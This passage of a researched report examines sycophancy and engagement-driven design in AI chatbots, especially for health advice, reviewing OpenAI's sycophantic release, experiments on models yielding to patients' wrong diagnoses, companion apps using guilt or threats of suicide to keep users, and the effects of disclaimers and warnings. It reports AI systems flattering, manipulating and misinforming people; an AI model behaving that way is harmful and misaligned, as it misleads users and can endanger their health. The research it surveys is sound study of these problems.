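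OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was flattering them excessively. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

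On 2 May, OpenAI described the release as "the wrong call". It believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. It promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block future releases even when A/B tests looked good.

The A/B test did not detect the problem because it measured what users liked, and many users like agreement. The man with the tight chest might well give the agreeable reply a thumbs-up and come back the next day. If he had heart disease, he would probably find out long after the test ended.

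Restoring the earlier version, a late-March update called GG, didn't fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### Did OpenAI intend this?

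People who call a chatbot "designed to be addictive" may be making any of three claims. The strongest is that the company *intended* people to rely on the chatbot too much. A weaker one is that overreliance was a *foreseeable side effect* of a feature the company chose for another reason. The weakest is that the chatbot's behaviour was an *accident of training* that nobody chose or expected.

The flattery in HH seems to have begun as an accident of training, since it came from several changes that had each looked harmless. Neither account suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted a flattering model. The company wanted people to return, but that doesn't mean it wanted them to become dependent.

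The decision to release HH is harder to call an accident. OpenAI had already named sycophancy as a behaviour ChatGPT should avoid. Accounts differ on how much warning it had about HH. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. If they are right, the harm was foreseeable before the release. The risk of keeping GG was certainly foreseeable, because Altman had publicly described the fault.

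Some OpenAI staff had worried about this kind of harm for years. In 2020, the company's safety and policy researchers studied Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology, because its use had grown rapidly during the pandemic. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions, a sign of dependence. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back presented risks, and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

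### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them?

The best-known experiments on this question appeared in *Science* in March 2026. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Some disagreement was likely because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, but a few debatable cases can't explain a rate of 51%.

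They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic or one instructed not to be.

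After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic version felt about 25% more in the right than the other group and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more. They rated their willingness to use it again for similar questions about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "honest".

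Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy promotes dependence, but they measured participants' intention to return after a single conversation, and dependence would take much longer to show. Each participant also saw only one version, and the alternative chatbot disapproved of them, so some of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Almost half chose one of the other two, so a company could offer them a less agreeable chatbot without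 losing them.

The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Every other day, participants discussed personal matters, such as relationships and everyday habits, with one of the three kinds of chatbot or with none. People usually prefer to take such questions to friends and family, but this preference over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others.

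These effects are small, but they are better evidence than most research on heavy chatbot use because Ibrahim and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random. They suggest that agreeable chatbots can start to displace other sources of advice within weeks. But the researchers measured whom people felt inclined to ask, not whom they actually asked.

None of these experiments focused on illness. The result most relevant to health comes from another in the same series, in which people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They felt the sycophantic one gave them more certainty, but not more information or practical advice. Someone with a worrying symptom badly wants certainty, and an agreeable chatbot could make her feel certain without telling her anything new.

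### How often do models give in on medical questions?

Agreement is easier to judge in medicine than in personal conflicts, because a diagnosis can be wrong. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. Each model read a patient's description of their symptoms and listed the five most likely diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then insisted three times on a particular diagnosis without adding any medical information. Any move towards that diagnosis was therefore a response to pressure rather than evidence.

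On average, the models adopted the patient's false belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the belief was a plausible alternative to the right answer. Many models also accepted diseases that the researchers had made up. The table compares four of the nine models. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were the free models in the two most popular chat assistants when the researchers wrote the paper. MedGemma is a version of Gemma with extra medical training.

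| Result after three rounds of pressure | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | MedGemma-27B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its leading diagnosis (patient named a plausible wrong one) | 29.5% | 41.5% | 48.3% | 79.2% |
| Adopted an invented disease | 0% | 2.8% | 26.2% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy lost on exam-style cases (patient named a plausible wrong diagnosis) | about 12 points | about 12 points | 17.1 points | 31.9 points |

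Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the plausible wrong diagnosis in only 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations. They changed their leading diagnosis much more often than that because they frequently switched to a third diagnosis that nobody had suggested. When a patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65% of conversations on average. Some of these changes may have been improvements, so the loss of accuracy is the fairest measure of harm. A fall of 12 points is far better than 32, but it is still large given that the patient offered no new facts.

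How often models gave in also depended on how patients argued. Models gave in most often, in 43.0% of conversations, to patients who claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had repeatedly dismissed. For the other three types of patient who named a diagnosis, the average rates ranged from 12.6% to 21.9%. One of these types was anxious and cited things read online, and another feared a serious diagnosis and argued for a more acceptable one. Sycophancy may therefore confirm a patient's fear, such as a woman's insistence that a lump is cancer, or give false comfort, such as to a man who insists that his chest pain is stress.

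Manoranjan and colleagues open with the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia who died after acting on an AI's false claim that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son asked two doctors who had written a study the AI cited, and both contradicted the AI, but Riley had lost valuable time before he relented. The AI gave Riley false information as well as agreeing with him, so making it better at resisting pressure from users might not have saved him.

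The test probably differs from real use. The patients used clinical terms that few people would know, and no real patient would press exactly the same claim three times. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning, which might have helped the models detect the error or justify it.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates in *Why LLMs Give In*. They asked five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 500 medical questions based on US government health websites. When a user challenged a correct answer with a false claim, the models gave in 7.0% of the time. When the false claim was already in the opening question, they accepted it 2.5% of the time. Much of the gap between the two studies may be because most of these questions had a settled answer, whereas several diseases can fit the same symptoms.

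Ping and colleagues also found that models gave in to 5.1% of challenges from people presented as laypeople and 9.0% from people presented as physicians. Results differed more between questions than between models, so a single sycophancy rate for a chatbot is hard to interpret without knowing what people asked it.

Simulations can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closer by analyzing about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Health and wellness was the largest topic, at 27%. An automatic grader, itself a version of Claude, found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall and 18% of those where the user pushed back. Anthropic singles out relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%), but not health, as exceptions with much higher rates.

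Newer models seem less sycophantic. Anthropic created training examples from the kinds of pressure that had made Claude give in during conversations about relationships. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on that topic, and it improved on others too. Anthropic changed many things between the two models, so the new examples may not account for all of the improvement. But the improvement shows that a company can reduce sycophancy when it measures the problem, and the results for Claude Sonnet 5 show that some sycophancy remains on medical questions.

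### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Product design can also increase reliance. *Dark patterns* are interface designs that steer users against their own interests, such as letting them subscribe with one click but requiring a phone call to cancel. A chatbot's conversation can itself be a dark pattern, and the clearest examples come from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance.

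*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how six of these apps reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with each companion before sending a farewell. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and looked for attempts to make the user stay, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?"), a hint of something more to come, or a description of grabbing the user's arm.

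| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no such replies, so companions built on language models don't have to behave this way. It was also the only one of the six that didn't sell premium extras at the time.

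De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these farewells work by having 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who received an ordinary goodbye sent 0.23 more messages on average, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6. They describe the effect as up to 14 times more engagement, which amounts to about three extra messages and 82 extra seconds.

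When the app hinted at something more, people stayed out of curiosity, while other tactics made them angry enough to reply. Enjoyment did not explain any of the effects. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, 75.4% of people said again that they wanted to leave. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app, so a company that uses them to prolong conversations may lose customers.

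Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, describe extreme cases of AI encouraging reliance. They interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers found many participants through online communities, so the study can't show how common such cases are.

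These messages don't prove intent, even though the apps earn money when people stay, because a company need not have written them. Language models learn from stories in which lovers beg each other to stay, so a companion can produce such lines as an accident of training. The researchers also talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and Character.ai's users create their own, so some of these lines may come from the way someone wrote a character. But the pattern is now public, so a company that leaves it in place can hardly claim it didn't foresee the effect.

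### How far do health assistants resemble companion apps?

Companion apps and health assistants use similar models, and both can earn money from frequent use. But companion apps sell a relationship, so users expect them to express feelings. Someone who asks a health assistant about a rash wants an answer, and would find it strange if the assistant claimed to be lonely.

Appeals to curiosity carry over from companion apps to health advice more easily than appeals to guilt. An assistant could end an answer about headaches with "There's one warning sign most people miss. Would you like to know what it is?" This would be a medical version of the manipulative farewell, and fear might make it more effective than any tactic in the companion experiment. It would also be dangerous, because some people would leave without reading about the warning sign.

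People also use general-purpose chatbots for something close to companionship. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who already used these chatbots at least once a week for emotional or mental health support. Eight also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had begun with practical tasks and gradually moved on to personal matters. Some had lost access to therapy or couldn't afford it, and many valued being able to talk at any hour without feeling judged.

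Several participants felt the chatbot made it hard to stop. One complained that "every chat ends with a series of questions", and another told it to stop asking, but it still had the last word. A third said that its questions "really made me spiral worse" during a difficult time, and that talking to a human therapist had resolved the problem. Some sessions lasted four hours, and one man who cut down noticed "a little bit of withdrawal".

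Participants also disliked the chatbot's constant agreement, which they called "glazing". Many had written instructions telling it not to do this. They had to keep correcting it, which is hardest when someone is upset.

Vecchione and colleagues argue that companies design chatbots for engagement and that the harms are foreseeable. They separate deliberate choices, such as a warm manner, from behaviour that may emerge in training, such as sycophancy. Their interviews are good evidence of how the products feel to people who rely on them, but weak evidence of what companies intended, because participants could only guess at that. The study recruited people who already used chatbots for support, so it can't show how often ordinary users have these experiences.

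### Features that bring people back to a health assistant

Some product features could increase reliance on health advice even if the model never flattered anyone. All of them have good uses, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company added them to help users or to retain them. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, validation was the only design feature that clearly distinguished users who felt dependent from those who didn't. But people may not notice which features affect them, so experiments would be more convincing.

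*Closing offers*, such as "Would you like me to explain what your other results mean?", can be useful in health conversations. In the Oxford trial, people often left out information that the model needed, and a good question at the end of a reply could have prompted them to provide it. The answer to "Did the headache come on suddenly?" may change the advice. An offer to list ten more causes of headache probably won't, but it will keep an anxious person reading. De Freitas and colleagues measured how such hooks affect people who talk to AI companions, and Vecchione and colleagues recorded complaints about them in general-purpose chatbots. Neither study compared a health assistant with and without closing offers, though a company could easily do so in an A/B test.

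*Memory* lets a chatbot use what someone told it in earlier conversations. A person who has mentioned a penicillin allergy doesn't have to mention it again. But memory can preserve a mistake. If the man with the tight chest once blamed it on stress, the chatbot may treat that as fact a month later. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, although it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

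Memory may also make people feel that the chatbot knows them, but the feeling doesn't require it. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot even though the researchers erased its memory after every conversation. Memory might make the feeling grow faster, but the trial couldn't test this.

*Linked records* give the model facts that a patient may not know or may describe badly. In the test of ChatGPT Health, adding reassuring test results greatly reduced needless advice to see a doctor. Accurate information may also make a model less likely to accept false claims. When Ping and colleagues put the verified answer to a medical question into the model's instructions, it accepted false claims less often, though the rate after a challenge fell only from 7.8% to 6.3%. But a patient's records are not a verified answer, and they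 nearly always contain a few slightly abnormal numbers that a worried person can ask about. KFF's polls measure how many people share their records with an AI, but not whether those people then ask more questions or see a doctor less.

*Warm personas* can help a frightened or ashamed person describe a symptom. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT users can choose a "friendly" personality or a more "candid" one. But warmth may change what the model tells people as well as how it sounds. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on friendlier versions of ordinary chatbot replies. The models' error rate on medical exam questions rose by 8.6 percentage points.

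Across four kinds of question, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. When three of the original models were instead trained on blunt, unemotional replies, they did about as well as before or better, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the errors. The models are now old, and newer ones may be able to combine warmth with accuracy. But the warm models did worst in conditions that are common when people ask about their health, since these people are often upset and often have a theory about what is wrong.

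When Cheng and colleagues made the wording of a reply warmer but kept its verdict the same, people were no more convinced that they were in the right. A friendly tone may therefore do little harm by itself. The larger danger is that a model trained to sound friendly also becomes less willing to contradict the user.

*Agents that contact the user first* remove the need to ask. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents that can act on a user's behalf without waiting for a new question. This could help people follow health advice. An agent that tells someone to take a reading and go to hospital if it is high could ask for the result an hour later and repeat the instruction.

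The same ability could also create a habit, since each message prompts the user to return, as a symptom used to do. De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of messages at the end of a conversation, but not of messages that start one. The effect would depend largely on why the agent sent the message. A company could send a check-in because the earlier advice called for one or because the user had not opened the app for three days, and the wording would be much the same. Asking whether a swollen calf has got worse could send someone with a blood clot to hospital in time, but asking the woman with the lump how her neck feels tonight could make her press it again.

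## Do warnings and design changes help people rely more wisely?

Most features that encourage reliance also have good uses, so the usual remedy is to keep them and warn people. A warning can make people doubt everything a chatbot tells them, which only raises their threshold for accepting an answer. Or it can make them doubt wrong answers more than right ones, which raises d′, the measure of how well they tell the two apart.

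Take the woman in the earlier example who read 100 chatbot answers, 90 of them right, with a d′ of 0.6. A label that says "AI can make mistakes" under all 100 answers might make her stricter, but it can't tell her which ones to doubt. Now suppose the chatbot marks only the answers it is unsure of, which include 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. She rejects those and accepts the rest. (These numbers are invented.)

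| Warning | Right answers rejected (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| The same warning on every answer | 24.4 | 5 | 0.6 |
| A warning on doubtful answers only | 9 | 4 | 1.5 |

The selective warning catches more errors and costs her far fewer good answers, though she knows no more medicine than before.

### How many answers carry a disclaimer?

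Chatbots tell people that they are not doctors less often than they used to. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and looked for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. These disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 models, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

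The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the exact size of the fall depends partly on which models the researchers included. That model added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines, even though a wrong dose or a missed interaction can do serious harm.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which remains very common. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), the newest large count, examined 35,055 answers from 41 models to mental health questions. Disclaimers appeared in 11% of answers and advice to consult a professional in 85%. Such advice appeared in 95% of answers when the question came from a patient or a family member. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol advised nearly all of these people to consult a professional but almost never told them that it was not one. The share of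 answers with a disclaimer ranged from under 2% for 21 of the models to 91% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

Mental health questions attracted more disclaimers even in 2022, so the 11% doesn't show that disclaimers have come back since 2025. Disclaimer rates also depend on what is counted. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 82.8% of written answers about low back pain, but in only 28% of answers to questions that included an image.

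Advice to see a professional is more useful than a disclaimer, but only if it depends on the problem. Advice that nearly everyone gets does little to help each person judge her own case. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025 for *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. All four recommended care more urgently when the problem was more urgent, as a selective warning should. But three of them told people outright to see a professional in 88% or 89% of answers. Two human raters had judged 77 of the questions suitable for self-care or a later visit. Even if each of those three models sent everyone else to a professional, it must also have sent at least about 50 of these 77 people.

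### What happens when people learn about the risks

A longer warning might work better than a line of small print. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* with 500 American adults. Everyone read the same five scripted conversations about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. A baseline group of 116 saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", below the chat.

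The other 384 first read a set of cards. Each card named a risk, gave an example health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. The cards came in four versions, covering either general risks of language models or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how these models work.

The cards lowered general trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate fall of 0.45 standard deviations (*d* = −0.45; this *d* compares two groups and is unrelated to d′). The health-specific cards lowered trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than the general ones. Explaining how the models work had a slightly smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

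People were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot with the cards (average 3.85) than without them (3.97), and the difference is easily explained by chance. This may not be a failure, because some of that confidence needed to fall. In the baseline group, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them.

The cards brought people who scored low on a short test of AI knowledge closer to those who scored high, mainly by lowering their trust. Only the high scorers became more confident about when to rely on AI, while people who dislike effortful thinking became less confident. These comparisons were exploratory, and there were so many that one or two of the results may be due to chance.

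The effect also depended on the task. Reading the cards shifted people's preferences from chatbots towards search engines for medical questions (*d* = −0.29) and for help with living with a condition (*d* = −0.30). The shift for therapy was similar in size but not quite statistically significant. The cards had no clear effect on preferences for lifestyle advice or companionship. For companionship, people preferred a chatbot to a search engine with or without the cards.

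Zhou and colleagues didn't ask participants to tell good answers from bad ones, so the experiment can't show whether the cards helped them do so. Some comments suggest they might. One participant had seen nothing wrong with some of the chatbot's replies until the cards explained the problem. But many participants concluded only that they should verify important information, and few said what they would check or how. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which a message about AI's weaknesses reduced people's general trust in it, but false information from an AI still influenced their reasoning.

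The best result for a plain disclaimer comes from an older experiment, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). It reports that a disclaimer that stayed on the screen made people better at following a model's good advice and ignoring its bad advice on questions from the American law school admission test, but not on a second task. A reminder may help most when people can work out the answer themselves, as they can with a logic puzzle but often can't with a symptom. In the survey by Denecke and Gabarron, disclaimers on health advice had no consistent effect.

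### Telling people what a chatbot can't do

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for stress, sleep and similar problems. Some descriptions of the chatbot included a *professional-boundary warning* that it could not replace diagnosis, therapy or crisis care, and that students in severe distress should contact a professional. Some included a promise to protect students' data. The students then rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale.

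| Average rating | Neither message | Privacy promise only | Boundary warning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would rely on it too much | 3.10 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Would seek professional help if needed | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 3.96 |
| Would use it for suitable, limited support | 3.28 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 4.00 |

The last row shows that students who read the warning were slightly more willing to use the chatbot for the things it could do. This matters to companies because it suggests that being honest about a chatbot's limits need not put people off.

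The reported effects on overreliance are probably too large. Students read a warning that the chatbot was no substitute for a professional, and a few minutes later they answered a survey question about whether they would treat it as one. They could give the right answer just by remembering the warning. Zhang and colleagues also call one of their measures "calibrated trust", but it is based on how far students say they both value the chatbot and recognise its limits. No one used a chatbot in the study, so it could not test whether students' trust matched the quality of the advice.

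### Making people decide first

*Cognitive forcing* makes people think before they accept an answer. A system might hide its advice until the user has committed to a judgement, or ask the user why the advice could be wrong. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose. A health chatbot would have the man with a tight chest record his plan to stay at home before it showed him the reply. If the reply then told him to have his heart checked, he would at least notice the disagreement.

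The best-known result predates ChatGPT. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing designs reduced overreliance on an AI's suggestions more than explanations did. But the designs that worked best were often the most frustrating to use, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

Later results are mixed. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people had to start comparing each pair of faces before seeing an AI's verdict. No version of this design made them significantly more accurate overall than showing the verdict immediately. When people could choose whether to see the verdict, they avoided some of the AI's errors by not asking for it, but also missed some of its correct answers. They were more likely to follow the advice when they asked for it, whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they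 asked when unsure.

Forcing people to decide first could make them resist a chatbot's good health advice as well as its bad advice. In the Oxford trial, people without a chatbot tended to underestimate how urgent a problem was. Someone who has just written "stay at home" may defend that decision even when a chatbot correctly tells him to go to hospital. None of these experiments tested forcing on people deciding what to do about their own symptoms.

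### Showing doubt and showing sources

An *uncertainty display* marks the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong. It could work like the selective warning in the first table, but only if the model is more uncertain where it is wrong and people notice the display. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, highlighting uncertain passages helped people resist wrong advice on the law school questions. They also seemed to follow less of the right advice, though that drop could have been due to chance. On the second task, highlighting made them significantly less likely to follow advice they should have taken. Bold type helped even less for people comparing discharge instructions, but it marked important details rather than uncertain ones.

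The evidence for linking to sources is stronger. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people saw right and wrong answers, with or without clickable sources and with or without an explanation. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Few other remedies have done both in the same experiment.

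*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined cases where a physician and a model disagreed. It compared answers that had a citation the physician judged to support them with answers that had no such citation.

| When physician and model disagreed | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
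| Physician right, model wrong: adopted the model's answer | 8% | 65% |

If we treat these rows as H and F, d′ falls from about 1.0 to about 0.35. This calculation is rough because the rows cover different cases and the researchers did not assign supporting citations at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may also have been more inclined to see support for it. The result is still worrying because these readers were trained to evaluate sources.

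Both studies can be right. A link exposes an error when the page contradicts the answer, but a page can also support every sentence of an answer that is wrong for a particular patient. For example, an article may correctly say that pulled muscles cause most swollen calves, but a woman whose calf swells after a long flight may still have a clot. Links also help only people who open them, and about a third of the people in the quiz by Yazan and colleagues never opened an ordinary web page.

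### A watchdog beside the chat

A separate program could warn people while they talk to a chatbot. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built one that checks each reply for manipulation, such as flattery, favouring a brand or claiming human experiences. When it finds any, a cartoon dog beside the chat barks and asks the user to reconsider.

The researchers instructed a chatbot to manipulate people at ten set points, then asked 150 Americans to use it to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. One group had no help. Two groups learned about the tricks beforehand, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The last two groups got the barking dog, one with a warning they could dismiss and the other with a warning that blocked the chat until they typed a reply.

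| Group (30 people each) | Followed the manipulative suggestions |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing plus writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning clearly worked better than no help. When the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than its neighbour, half the people without help chose the praised hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissable warning. The warning that required a reply, a kind of cognitive forcing, had no detectable benefit. The difference between the two warnings could have been due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that forcing made things worse.

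The warnings made people somewhat more resistant to manipulation but no better at spotting it. In every group, most people flagged none of the manipulative messages, and the warnings did not make them more aware afterwards that manipulation had taken place. If people resisted only because they were warned, they would probably lose the benefit once the warnings were removed.

The dog also gave too many warnings. The researchers' script gave people with the dismissable warning about 13 alerts in 28 replies, including about 4 false alarms. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people gradually stop noticing repeated warnings. The compliance figures cover only suggestions that came with manipulation, so they don't show whether people also turned down good suggestions. Some of the manipulative messages contained sensible suggestions after a compliment. The hotel choice is better evidence of improved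 judgement because one option was plainly worse.

A health version would have to recognise bad medical advice as well as flattery, and it would read every symptom its user typed. For that reason, the researchers want such a program to run on the user's own device, but their prototype sent the conversations to a server.

### Changing the assistant itself

The remedies so far leave the user to deal with a flawed answer. A company could instead change what the assistant does, and an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital suggests that such choices can affect medical care. *Directional AI Advice* randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached cautions to most mentions of medicines but freely recommended tests.

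Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. Even so, the share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. Physicians found these patients' descriptions of their symptoms clearer, but the patients were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the physician's advice. *Directional AI Advice* found no sign of worse health in the short term, but it doesn't show whether the prescriptions avoided were unnecessary. It randomised access to the chatbot, not the cautions, so something else about the conversations may have contributed to these changes.

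*Asking for missing symptoms* before giving advice would help recover the details that people left out in the Oxford trial. This should improve discrimination more than a warning does, because it makes the advice better. Microsoft's system asks such questions, but a simulation answered them in its published test. An experiment with the public would compare the same model with and without the questions and score what people decide to do.

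Declining to guess works like the selective warning only if the model declines mostly when it would have been wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested a version that left out the direct answer, and people tended to rely less on the model whether its advice was good or bad. None of the experiments here compared how people fare with a health assistant that often guesses and with one that rarely does.

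*Naming the sign that should prompt urgent care* gives people a reason to change their plans later. "See a doctor if the cough lasts over three weeks" is more useful to someone with a fresh cough than "consult a professional". Chatbots already do this in most of the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, but that study had no patients, so it could not test whether people remember the sign or act on it.

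A chatbot *limiting repeated reassurance* would detect that the woman with the lump has asked the same question four times. It could point to its earlier answer, list the changes that would matter and suggest leaving the lump alone until morning. Therapists teach relatives to respond in a similar way, but none of the research described here tested a chatbot that does this. The main danger is that a repeated question may contain something new. If she writes that the lump has grown and she is losing weight, she needs a new answer, but a limit based only on the topic would block it.

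In August 2025 OpenAI added a pop-up to ChatGPT that suggests breaks during long sessions. It reads "is this a good time for a break?" and offers the buttons "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The announcement gave no evidence that it works. It also seems poorly suited to reassurance seeking, since someone who opens the app twenty times a day for two minutes each time may never have a long session. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, users who felt dependent had more frequent sessions than other users, but not longer ones.

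OpenAI said at the same time that ChatGPT should help people think through high-stakes personal decisions instead of deciding for them. That approach suits someone asking whether to leave a partner, but it would be a poor response to someone asking whether his chest pain needs an ambulance.

### Does friction drive people somewhere worse?

A warning or design change that makes a chatbot slower or less trusted may send people to a worse source or stop them from asking at all. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) points out that a chatbot may be the only affordable source of medical advice for people who lack access to care or face a language barrier. It adds that chatbots remove some of the social pressure that keeps people from asking health questions.

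Whether a general warning helps depends on how the chatbot compares with what people would do otherwise. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with headaches, 50 needed urgent care. When 40% of the 1,000 used their own judgement instead of following the cautious chatbot, 11 people who needed urgent care stayed at home. If a warning raised that share to 70%, between 15 and 16 would stay at home, though needless visits would fall from 152 to about 124. With the reassuring chatbot, which is worse than people's own judgement at catching urgent cases, the same warning would reduce missed cases slightly, from 23 to between 21 and 22.

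The limited evidence on where people would go instead of a chatbot is fairly reassuring. The cards used by Zhou and colleagues moved people towards search engines for medical questions. In the Oxford trial, search engines served people about as well as 2024 chatbots did, but newer chatbots may do better, and search results range from hospital pages to Reddit. In the vignette experiment, the boundary warning made students more willing to seek professional help. Both experiments measured only what people said they would be comfortable doing or intended to do, and neither focused on people with no access to care.

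The objection is strongest against warnings and delays that apply to every question. A question about a sudden headache can justify a warning or brief delay because the answer may change what someone does tonight, but a question about which foods contain iron needs neither. People without a doctor also can't act on "consult a professional" and need a different referral, such as a free nurse line or a pharmacist.

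Caution can also deprive patients of information. Flathers and colleagues described the same case of binge-eating disorder from the perspectives of a clinician, a relative and a patient, and asked the models what they would recommend. The models recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved for the condition in the United States, in 92% of answers to the clinician's version and 18% of answers to the patient's. The clinician's version used medical terms, which may explain part of the gap, and most answers did recommend the drug when the patient asked specifically about medication. But a patient who doesn't know such a drug exists is less likely to ask, and one without a doctor may have nobody else to tell her.

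## What do laws require, and could they change the incentives?

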